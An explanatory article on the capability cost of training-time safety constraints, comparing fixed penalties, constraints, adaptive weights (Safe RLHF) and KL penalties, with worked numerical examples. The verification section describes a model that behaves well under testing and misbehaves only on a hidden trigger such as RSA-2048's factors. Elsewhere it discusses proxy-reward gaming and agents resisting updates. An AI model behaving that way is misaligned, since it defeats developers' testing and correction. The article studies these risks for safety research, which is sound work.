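# What training-time safety constraints cost in capability: regularisation, permitted sets and approximate verification

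## What is restricted, and how the cost is counted

Training-time safety constraints are limits that developers place on a machine-learning model while it learns, so that the finished model avoids certain harmful behaviour. A developer can subtract points from the model's training score whenever it does something unwanted, or can state in advance which models are allowed and choose only among those. Either approach may make the finished model worse at its task. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or the safety tax; a plainer name is capability cost. Researchers can sometimes prove that a model keeps to its limits in a small control task, such as steering a simulated vehicle, but for a large language model they can only estimate how often it breaks them.

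### Policies, objectives and permitted sets

OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, which introduced a set of simulated tasks for studying safe learning, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip it completes and pays a fine for every collision. In reinforcement learning, the car tries different ways of driving, and training makes the ones that earn more money more frequent.

The car's *policy* is the rule that turns its sensor readings into steering and braking. A language model's policy turns a prompt into an answer. The *hypothesis class* is the set of all models, and so all policies, that the training procedure could in principle return. For a neural network, this set contains every policy that some setting of its weights would produce. Training searches the set for the policy that scores highest on the *training objective*, which for the car is the day's fares minus the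 day's fines.

Fares and fines are measurable stand-ins for what the designers want, which is to get passengers across town with nobody hurt. Such a stand-in is called a *proxy reward*. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists reward models among the proxies in common use. A reward model is a network that scores answers in place of a human judge. The agenda warns that AI systems can score high on a proxy without doing what their designers intended.

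The collision fine is a case of *regularisation*, a penalty inside the training objective that discourages unwanted behaviour without excluding it. The size of the fine is the *penalty weight*. A policy that crashes the car every day can still be chosen if its fares cover the fines. A *constraint* sets a limit, such as an average of one collision in ten days, and excludes any policy that exceeds it, however much that policy earns. The remaining policies form the *admissible set*, or permitted set.

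*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) gives the usual formal version. Let Π be the class of policies, J_C(π) the expected total cost of a policy π, J_R(π) its expected reward, and d the cost limit. The admissible policies are those in Π for which J_C(π) ≤ d, and the task is to find the one among them with the highest J_R(π). Because the limit applies to expected cost, a car with an admissible policy may still crash occasionally. An admissible set can also be defined without a cost that adds up over time. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* defines an aligned model as a member of a subset of functions that show certain desired behaviours.

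### Why a smaller set scores lower and can still be better

As an invented example, suppose the hypothesis class contains only three ways of driving. A trip earns a reward of 10, and a collision brings a penalty of 50. If asked, the designers would put the true harm of a collision at 500.

| Policy | Trips a day | Collisions a day | Training objective | Worth to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
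| Careful | 20 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Brisk | 26 | 0.1 | 255 | 210 |
| Reckless | 40 | 2 | 300 | −600 |

Without a constraint, perfect training returns the reckless policy. With a limit of 0.1 collisions a day, it returns the brisk one, and the objective falls from 300 to 255. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable objective, because every policy it permits was also available without it. It leaves that objective unchanged when the best policy overall already meets the constraint.

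That argument compares the best policy in each set on the same objective. The order reverses on the designers' own measure, because the constraint lowered proxy reward by 45 points but raised what they care about by 810 points. The constraint helped because the fine in the objective was ten times too small. If the fine had been 500, the brisk policy would have scored highest without any constraint, and the limit would have changed nothing. Stronger optimisation makes such mistakes matter more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites earlier work in which more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones.

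Raising the fine to 75 would also have ruled out the reckless policy in this example, but only narrowly, with the brisk policy scoring 252.5 and the reckless one 250. If the fare then doubled to 20, the reckless policy would win again by 650 to 512.5. OpenAI makes the same point about its car, noting that a fixed fine can leave reckless driving profitable when trips pay well enough, whereas a developer who sets an acceptable collision rate can have the training procedure raise the fine until the car meets it.

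### What "acceptable" has to mean

A collision limit is easy to write down, but it is much less clear what the permitted set should contain for a general-purpose system. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) reports two conditions from Paul Christiano, who mentored the work at OpenAI. The first is that designers can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. The second is that requiring a model to always behave acceptably must not make a hard problem much harder.

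Acceptable behaviour in this sense is a low standard, which allows honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest. A car that never leaves the garage is acceptable but earns no reward, which is why the first condition also includes a requirement on average reward. The properties Hubinger mentions as possible criteria for acceptability include corrigibility (the model does not resist correction by its operators), non-deception, and myopia (roughly, the model attends only to immediate results).

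Christiano's second condition concerns lost capability. It amounts to saying that the best acceptable model is nearly as good as the best model of any kind, and that finding it does not take much more work. Whether that is true depends on the rule, and a stricter rule can make the first condition easier to meet but the second harder. A rule against every manoeuvre that could end in a collision would satisfy the first condition and fail the second, since any driving could end in one. A rule that forbids only deliberate ramming barely reduces capability, but a car that obeys it and performs well might still be one nobody wants on the road.

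*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) argues that any goal that can be made corrigible can be turned into a corrigible version without a loss of performance, and describes a method for doing so. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block an update to itself without penalty, and when it accepts the update, that prediction sets its reward, so it has nothing to gain by resisting. The experiments use only two gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. They show that a safety rule can work in principle without reducing performance, but leave open whether a large model would learn it as well.

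### Three kinds of tax

LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned alternative, including developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. The tax can range from zero, which leaves no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum at which alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness. The entry says real cases will probably fall between these extremes, and it credits Christiano with two responses, which are to be willing to accept the tax or to find methods that lower it.

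Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, sorts the costs by kind:

- A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, such as researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. Leike's admittedly rough guess for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, is 5–20% of what it cost to develop GPT-3, the model underneath it.
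- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between a pretrained model and a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3 this took about nine months, and Leike put it at three once the team could reuse its code and data.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had drawn a similar distinction between performance, cost and date, though he compares a system with its rivals and Leike compares it with its own unaligned version. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures the safety tax both by the loss of general capability and by how complicated a technique is to add to an existing training pipeline, on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt simple techniques.

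Researchers commonly measure the performance tax by subtraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the pretrained model's score on a general set of tests minus the same model's score after safety training. But it is hard to judge how much a two-point drop on a benchmark matters, so Leike proposes converting the drop into computing power. If the aligned model needs T% more computing power at inference (while it is answering) to match the baseline's performance on some capability, the tax on that capability is T%. For example, if the aligned model matches the baseline only when it writes two answers to every question and keeps the better one (best-of-2), it uses twice the computing power, and the tax is 100%.

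Leike's second example overstates the tax. A model that runs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks generates 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times as many answers as the baseline, so the tax by his definition is 30%. He gets 40% (4 × 10%) because he counts all four answers as extra, although the baseline already includes one of them. The conversion also assumes that extra attempts help. If training has removed an ability altogether, no number of samples will bring it back, and the tax on that ability has no finite value.

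The tax a developer can accept depends on how the system is used. Leike thinks even 10% might be prohibitive in a market where customers switch easily. He tolerates far more for AI systems that do alignment research, because if that research would take 1% of the cost of developing the next system, a 1,000% tax would raise the research cost to 11% of that amount.

These figures mean little unless the level of safety is held fixed. One method may lower a benchmark score by only one point because it barely changes the model, while another lowers it by three points but removes nearly all of the harmful behaviour. Canale therefore defines capability cost at a safety target, which consists of a particular evaluation and a tolerated rate of violations. The cost is the capability the model loses in reaching that target, measured either as a drop on a fixed suite of tests or as the training compute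 equivalent to that drop. It can also be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, as Leike notes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures in language models, concludes from studies of several such trade-offs that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that a loss is unavoidable.

### Where the performance cost comes from

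Performance can be lost for several reasons that call for different remedies, and a single number for the loss doesn't separate them. In the car example, suppose the safety rule is the collision limit and the hypothesis class is now a realistic one with countless policies. The best policy that obeys the limit drives fast on open roads and slows near crossings. Nobody can determine a policy's collision rate just by inspecting it, so the developer sets a speed cap on every street, which is easier to check. Training then searches the policies that obey the cap, with limited data and time. The sequence might run as follows, with invented scores for task performance.

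| Model | Score | Lost at this step | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the hypothesis class | 100 | | |
| Best safe model | 95 | 5 | The safety rule itself |
| Best in the specified set | 88 | 7 | A permitted set drawn too narrowly |
| Model obtained | 84 | 4 | Imperfect training and testing |

The three losses add up to the total, 5 + 7 + 4 = 16, because each is measured from the score at which the previous step ended. Christiano's second condition applies most directly to the 5-point loss. A rule can meet that condition comfortably and still lower the score a lot in practice, because the developer described the safe policies badly or searched among them badly. In this example, a better description of safe driving could recover up to 7 points without exceeding the collision limit.

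Learning theory has long used a similar sum. The classical account weighs approximation error, from the choice of hypothesis class, against estimation error, from having limited samples. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) added error from approximate optimisation, since an exact solution can require too much computation. Lecture slides by Bottou give the total as the sum of the three errors. The safety version splits the loss from a restricted class into one part for the rule and one for its written form, and combines estimation and optimisation in the last step.

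The middle part appears in a proof in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The method keeps rewarding a policy for lowering its cost even after it has met the limit. The resulting policy is safer, but it stops some distance inside the permitted region, as if the developer had set a stricter limit. According to the paper, this restrictiveness limits the best reward the policy can reach.

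*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) reports a small experiment relevant to imperfect training and testing. The task is to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving a square workspace, and the planner works by sampling many possible courses of action and refining the best ones. A planner with no special treatment of constraints reached the goal by going straight through the obstacle. The experiment then degraded the planner's information. When the estimates of distance to the obstacle and the boundary were wrong, the planner became too cautious, which reduced its capability. When those distances were exact but the planner's internal model of motion had an 80% error in speed, it became overconfident and broke each constraint several times. The experiment used five random seeds in one simple environment, so it is more an illustration than a measurement,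 but it shows that errors in the planner's information can reduce either performance or safety.

The same caution applies to the table, where all three losses are positive only if the specified set lies inside the safe set and the model obtained lies inside the specified set. If the speed cap allows an unsafe policy that scores 97, the second step shows a gain of 2 points, but that policy causes collisions.

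The observed tax may also be smaller than 16 points, because training without a safety rule would not have found the best model either. If it had reached 97, a developer comparing the two trained models would measure a tax of 97 − 84 = 13 points, and the safety rule would account for only 1 of the 4 points in the last row.

### Showing that a model is in the set

A developer who has a model must still verify that it belongs to the permitted set. For most learned models this is possible only approximately, and a claim of approximate verification is complete when it states an input distribution, an error rate and a confidence level. The input distribution, D, specifies which inputs count and how often each occurs. The error rate, ε, is the largest share of inputs from D on which the model may break the rule. The confidence level, 1 − δ, means that a model whose true failure rate on D exceeds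 ε passes the test with probability at most δ.

For the car, such a claim might be that at most one trip in 1,000 ends in a collision, at 95% confidence, for daytime trips in dry weather in one city. A car that crashes more often than that would pass the test at most one time in twenty. Passing does not make a car 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on what share of the tested cars were safe. The claim does not cover driving at night, and it counts minor and serious collisions the same. A small ε also still allows many failures over a long service life. If each trip independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision in the first 1,000 trips is about 63%.

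Testing of this kind can also reduce capability. A car with one collision in 1,100 trips meets the limit, but after a short test the developer cannot reliably distinguish it from a car that exceeds the limit, and so must either test for longer or accept a more cautious car.

The choice of D matters most when the model meets new conditions. Hubinger points out that penalising unacceptable behaviour in the training objective gives only an average-case guarantee, which holds only while inputs in use come from the training distribution. Guarantees proposed for language models have a similar limitation, as the alignment team at UK AISI expects that proofs based on learning theory, if researchers can complete them, will usually guarantee success in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. Standard theory treats the remaining failures as random draws from D, but the worst case for safety is a capable model that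 controls which cases it fails on. A car that crashes at random on one trip in 1,000 can have the same ε as a car that crashes only when one particular passenger is on board.

Hubinger relays an extreme example from Christiano of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Nobody had publicly factored this very large number when Hubinger wrote, so testers could not produce the input and would measure a failure rate of zero. The model could still misbehave once someone published the factors.

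## When a penalty and a constraint give the same model, and when they do not

A developer who wants a self-driving car to have few collisions can train its driving model with a penalty for each collision or a limit on the number of collisions. Under certain conditions, every limit has a matching penalty that produces the same model. When those conditions fail, a limit can produce a model that no size of penalty would.

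### The two problems and what connects them

Let R(π) be the expected reward of a policy π and H(π) its expected harm. A developer who uses a penalty chooses a weight λ and solves

maximise R(π) − λH(π).

The constrained problem has the same form as before, with a limit d on harm:

maximise R(π) subject to H(π) ≤ d.

The *Lagrangian*, a standard tool of optimisation theory, puts both problems into one expression:

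L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(H(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian L is equivalent to solving the penalised problem. We recover the constrained problem if we instead minimise L over λ ≥ 0 for each policy, then choose the policy with the highest minimum. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound, so that policy is never chosen. If it is within the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals R(π). The chosen policy therefore maximises R(π) among the policies within the limit, which is the constrained problem.

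If the opponent must choose λ first, the problem becomes the *dual problem*, a search over fixed penalty weights. The model can then be trained against a known weight, which can only help, so the dual problem's value is never lower than the best reward under the constraint. The difference between the two is the *duality gap*. When the gap is zero, some penalty weight corresponds to the constraint's limit.

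Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, state the equivalence for policies. For every positive penalty weight there is a limit, and for every limit a weight, such that the two problems share the same optimal policies. The result rests on three assumptions:

- The set of policies is convex, which means that any mixture of two policies in the set also belongs to it.
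- At least one policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).
- The limit excludes the policy that would have won without it.

A policy that is optimal for some penalty weight is also optimal under a constraint whose limit equals that policy's harm. Any policy that met this limit with a higher reward would do no more harm, so it would also have scored higher under the penalty. This argument does not use convexity. Finding a penalty weight that gives the same policy as a given constraint requires a duality gap of zero, which Le and colleagues derive from convexity and Slater's condition.

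### Three models and a missing weight

Suppose a developer can choose among three finished models. The last four columns give each model's penalised score, R − λH, at four values of the weight λ.

| Model | Reward | Harm | λ = 5 | λ = 12 | λ = 14 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.30 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 0.10 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A harm limit of 0.10 rules out A, and B then beats C on reward by 7 to 6. No penalty weight selects B. Its score of 7 − 0.10λ exceeds C's score of 6 only when λ is below 10, and exceeds A's score of 10 − 0.30λ only when λ is above 15. A wins at every weight up to about 13.3 and C wins at every weight beyond that, so gradually raising the weight makes harm drop from 0.30 straight to 0. Meeting the limit this way lowers reward by 4 points, compared with 3 under the constraint.

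The equivalence fails here because three separate models do not form a convex set. The developer can make the set convex by choosing a model at random for each request. Using A for a third of requests and C for the rest gives an average reward of (10 + 6 + 6)/3 = 7.33 and an average harm of (0.30 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.10. This mixture meets the limit, and its reward is 0.33 higher than B's, which is the duality gap for the three separate models.

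Mixing closes the gap, and the matching penalty weight is 13.3. But A, C and every mixture of the two score 6 at that weight, so training on the penalised objective could still return A instead of the mixture that meets the limit.

The average also does not show how the harm is spread. One request in three goes to A, which has three times the permitted harm, whereas B meets the limit on its own. If the developer draws a model once and keeps it, the chance of permanently deploying A is one in three.

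Le and colleagues use mixtures of this kind. Their method trains a series of policies under changing weights, keeps them all, and picks one at random at the start of each run. They tested it on previously collected data from two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a frozen lake on an 8 × 8 grid, and its chance of stepping into a hole must not exceed 0.1. The mixture met this limit and did as well at reaching the goal as a policy trained without the limit, so the constraint caused no visible loss of capability.

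The second task was a car-racing game with limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane. Le and colleagues set each limit at 75% of an unconstrained driver's level. The mixture met both limits and drove about as well as the unconstrained driver. A comparison method that used the same weights, each held fixed for a whole run, drove well but broke the limits. It also used a different learning algorithm, so the fixed weights may not explain the whole difference. For developers who want a single policy, Le and colleagues suggest picking the best one from the mixture. With the three models above, that would mean deploying A, which breaks the limit, or C, which earns less than B.

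Reinforcement learning often avoids the gap because a policy can act at random. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap vanishes for a general class of policies, so penalties and constraints reach the same set of best trade-offs. The result holds approximately for policies with a limited number of parameters, such as neural networks, if they are flexible enough. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the gap is zero even though the problem is not convex in the policy.

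Uncertainty about the environment can bring the gap back. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the designer knows a probability only to within a range and plans for the worst value in it. The gap is positive in this example but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

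### The argument against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements, partly because the right weight may not exist. Their example asks for the lowest value of cos x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. With ε = 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x. If the weight c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x takes its highest value. These two extremes correspond to models A and C, and no weight can reach the continuous range of options between them.

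Even where a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a neural network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. The first two penalty weights left 25% and 85% of the parameters in use, and getting close to 50% took five more runs. They report that a constrained method can solve the same problem in one run.

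Ramirez and colleagues also trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, gave an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left it at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They also tested a method that adjusts the weight during training, with a step size that controls how fast the weight changes. It hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid. At the target the classifier was 84% accurate, against 74% for the penalised model closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, so the 10-point difference partly reflects the coarseness of the grid.

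Their remaining objection is about accountability. Outsiders can check whether a model meets a stated limit, and a developer who relaxes that limit visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. A language model that is supposed to give no unsafe answers might then give a few in exchange for slightly better help, although nobody wrote down that trade.

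The criticism applies only to penalties that weight all harm at a fixed rate. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the amount by which a model exceeds its limit. In the three-model example, with a limit of 0.10, the excess is 0.20 for A and zero for B and C. The scores become 10 − 0.20λ, 7 and 6, so B scores highest at every weight λ above 15. A penalty that includes the limit can therefore give the same model as a constraint.

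### What fixed penalties have in their favour

A fixed penalty gives training a single objective, which standard software can optimise without extra variables. It also suits quantities with no natural threshold. For example, a developer may want a chatbot to be less long-winded without being able to say how many words are too many. Ramirez and colleagues accept both points and grant that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough when some trade-off is acceptable.

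Training is also more stable when the penalty weight is fixed. If the weight changes during training, each change in the weight alters the model, which in turn changes the weight, and harm can swing above and below the limit without settling. This happened in the sine and cosine example, where the simplest adjustment method failed to converge. Ramirez and colleagues had to add a controller that damps the changes, after which the method found the right answer at every limit they tested. The controller has its own settings to tune. The extra computing time was about 5% in the classification task and under 2% in the sparsity task.

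A penalised problem also always has an answer. If the developer set the harm limit at 0.05 and model C did not exist, no model would qualify, but a penalty would still return A or B. This is convenient when the limit expresses a preference, but when it is a strict safety requirement, the developer gets an unacceptable model without any warning. A method that adjusts the penalty weight does give a warning, because the weight keeps growing when no model can meet the limit.

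### Adjusting the weight during training

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this approach to language models. They built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. Safe RLHF separates helpfulness from harm and works as follows:

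1. Annotators label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A refusal to explain how to become a serial killer ranks low on the first scale and high on the second.
2. A reward model learns the helpfulness rankings. A separate cost model learns the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.
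3. The developers set a limit on the average cost. Dai and colleagues used 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two.
4. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and training adjusts it to increase (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 reward and cost count equally, and at λ = 3 cost carries three quarters of the weight.
5. The weight λ rises if the running average of cost is above the limit and falls if it is below. Steps 4 and 5 then repeat.

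The rule for step 5 is

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average cost − limit),

where α sets the speed of adjustment. In the third round α was 0.04 and λ started at 1. If the average cost were −1, it would be 2 above the limit of −3, so ln λ would rise by 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08 and λ would become about 1.08. The penalty grows in this case even though the average answer already counts as harmless. If the average cost then fell to −5, the next update would bring λ back to about 0.99 and leave more room for helpfulness. Training also penalises departure from the model that started the round.

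Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model with hostile prompts and added the successful ones to the training data. Human annotators rated 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also compared the models' answers in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, which are best known for rating chess players. The final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means that judges would prefer its answers to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

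These results do not measure how much the constraint reduced capability. Alpaca had been trained to follow instructions but not on human preferences, so the rise in helpfulness reflects both the gain from preference training and any loss from the constraint. A cleaner test would compare two models trained on the same helpfulness data, one with the constraint and one without. The 2.45% applies to single answers to one set of prompts, and the paper does not cover longer conversations.

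Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF on both qualities, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is evidence that adjusting the weight during training helps in practice, but it does not prove that no fixed weight could match it. If λ settles late in training, a run with λ fixed at that value would have the same final objective. The best fixed weight may have been one they did not try, or the changing weight may have helped training find a better model.

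The limit also applies to the cost model's estimate of harm, which can be wrong. In the third round, the cost model correctly classified about 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that the method is also expensive, because developers have to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model.

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier versions of Safe RLHF had only experimental support, and gives two algorithms that provably converge to the best solution under its assumptions. Convergence only describes where training ends, so a model can still break the limit along the way, as the racing policy broke its braking limit in early rounds. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)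 is stricter and requires every policy used during training to meet the limits, including those that developers run only to collect feedback.

### Whether the limit holds on new data

A model can meet its limit on the training data and exceed it in use. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, work out when a limit carries over. They start from *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the standard theory of learning from samples. A hypothesis class is PAC learnable if, given enough samples, a learner can find a model whose average loss on new data from the same distribution is within ε of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. The constrained version, PACC, requires two things to hold together with that probability:

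- The model's average loss is within ε of the lowest that any model in the class can achieve under the constraints.
- The model's average harm is at most d + ε. For a rule that applies to every single case, the model obeys it on all but a share ε of cases.

Their main result is that, for bounded losses, a class is PACC learnable exactly when it is PAC learnable. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to (V + log(1/δ))/ε², where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the hypothesis class is. The same formula holds for PAC learning, so in this sense constraints do not make learning harder. In both cases, halving ε takes about four times as much data.

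The guarantee allows harm slightly above the limit, up to 0.11 on new data when d = 0.10 and ε = 0.01. A developer who needs harm of at most 0.10 has to train with a limit of 0.09. Among the three models, that excludes B and leaves C, whose reward is one point lower. Fixed penalties have a weaker guarantee, because the classical theory covers only the combined score, which could stay the same on new data even if reward and harm were both higher than in training.

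The theorem assumes that the learner can solve the constrained problem on its training samples, which is hard for a neural network. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore analyse a method that adjusts penalty weights, much like the one in Safe RLHF. They prove that it still meets the limits to within ε, but its loss may exceed the optimum by an additional amount:

(1 + the sum of the penalty weights at the optimum) × M × ν.

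Here ν measures how closely the network can imitate the functions in the ideal hypothesis class, and M measures how sharply the losses respond to a change in the model's output. Strict limits have large weights. If the weights sum to 9, the same imperfection in the network can reduce performance ten times as much as it would with no active constraint. Some of the capability loss under a strict limit can therefore come from the network's limited flexibility. A richer network would reduce that loss but would also need more data.

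The proof requires convex losses and a convex ideal class, but the network need not be convex in its parameters. It also assumes that training nearly solves the problem for each setting of the penalty weights before changing them. Chamon and Ribeiro update the weights sooner in their experiments, and they acknowledge that the convergence guarantee then no longer holds. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) extends the theory to non-convex losses.

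For large language models, the required sample sizes are far too large to be practical. Even if V were only as large as the number of parameters, a model with 7 billion parameters and ε = 0.01 would need 7 × 10⁹ / 0.0001 = 7 × 10¹³ examples, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. This is a worst-case formula, and real models may need far fewer examples, but the formula cannot be used to certify them.

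Chamon and Ribeiro's tests were much smaller. In one, a network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without a constraint, it changed its answer for about 8% of people when the researchers reversed their recorded gender. With a constraint applied to each person individually, the network was insensitive to gender on over 99% of the test set.

In the other test, a network sorted pictures of clothing with 93.5% accuracy but got every picture wrong after small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. A constraint on performance under such attacks made the network more robust to them but less accurate on unaltered pictures. The loss of accuracy stayed small when training used attacks of many different strengths.

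### What a limit on average harm leaves open

A model that gives 1,000 answers under an average harm limit of 0.10 can meet the limit with a harm of 0.10 in every answer, or with 999 harmless answers and one with a harm of 100. A fixed penalty also treats these two cases the same, because it multiplies the same average by a weight.

Dai and colleagues first wrote a constraint that required every answer to be harmless. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a rule on every possible answer. Harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −6 and one with a cost of +20 average −3.4, which satisfies a limit of −3. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation".

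Several later methods replace or strengthen the limit on average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents a method designed to give statistical confidence that the trained model meets its limit, which Safe RLHF does not formally provide. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. A shield does not rely on an average, because it blocks or replaces individual actions.

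*Everywhere Learning* (2026) trains models under limits that apply to each input, so a good answer to one input cannot make up for a bad answer to another. But a guarantee based on samples still allows violations of any severity in a fraction ε of cases.

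## Penalising departure from a trusted model

Besides its penalty on harm, Safe RLHF had a penalty that grew as the model moved away from the version that started the training round. Most RLHF includes such a penalty. The trusted model is called the *reference policy*, and it is usually the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Developers penalise departure from it because the reward model was trained on answers like the reference policy's, so its scores are less reliable for other kinds of answers.

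### The objective and its solution

Let x be an answer, r(x) its reward, π₀ the reference policy and β the penalty weight. Training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[ln(π(x)/π₀(x))].

Here E_π means the average over answers that π gives. The KL divergence is therefore the average logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of giving an answer to the reference policy's. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*.

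Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why some such term is necessary. Without it, the best policy gives the single highest-scoring answer every time, and this would happen even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is highest, at zero, only when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

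The coefficient β sets how much reward justifies a given departure. If one answer scores β points more than another, its odds relative to that answer are multiplied by e, about 2.7. In the invented example below, the reference policy gives a plain answer (reward 1) 70% of the time, a good one (reward 2) 29.9% of the time and a rare one (reward 5) 0.1% of the time.

| β | Plain | Good | Rare | Average reward | KL in nats |
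|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 1.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 58.3% | 41.1% | 0.6% | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 44.7% | 51.9% | 3.5% | 1.66 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 37.5% | 50.6% | 3.40 | 3.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 4.99 | 6.88 |

The highest possible average is 5, and no positive β reaches it. This shortfall is the capability lost to the penalty, and it is deliberate. Korbak and colleagues note that training almost always has to sacrifice some reward to stay close to the reference policy. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes the approach as forgoing optimal policies. Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on what the rare answer is. The penalty holds back a useful ability if the answer is a correct proof that the reference policy almost never finds, but it prevents a failure if the answer is gibberish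 that the reward model happens to score highly. The formula treats both cases alike because it contains only the answer's reward and its reference probability.

Measurements of the cost are mixed. *iADD* (2026), a paper on image generators, compared methods at equal diversity and at equal reward. Adding a KL penalty reduced exploitation of the reward function but still did worse than the paper's own method, which has no such penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, in language models, training with an explicit penalty produced more proxy reward than training without one at the same KL distance, but no more true reward. A developer might therefore do about as well by stopping training early instead of adding the penalty.

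### What a budget in nats allows

A penalty weight β corresponds to a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, just as a penalty on harm can correspond to a limit on harm. Suppose the reference policy shows some behaviour in one output in a million. Training can make the behaviour certain with the least KL divergence by keeping those outputs in their existing proportions and dropping all the others. Each remaining output becomes a million times more likely, so the KL divergence is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. The change improves the penalised objective if it raises average reward by more than 13.8β, which is 1.38 points when β = 0.1.

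The divergence from the trusted model grows slowly with how rare the behaviour is under that model. Always producing a behaviour that the trusted model produces once in a billion outputs gives a divergence of 20.7 nats, compared with 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million behaviour. Raising the one-in-a-million behaviour to only 1% of outputs gives 0.08 nats.

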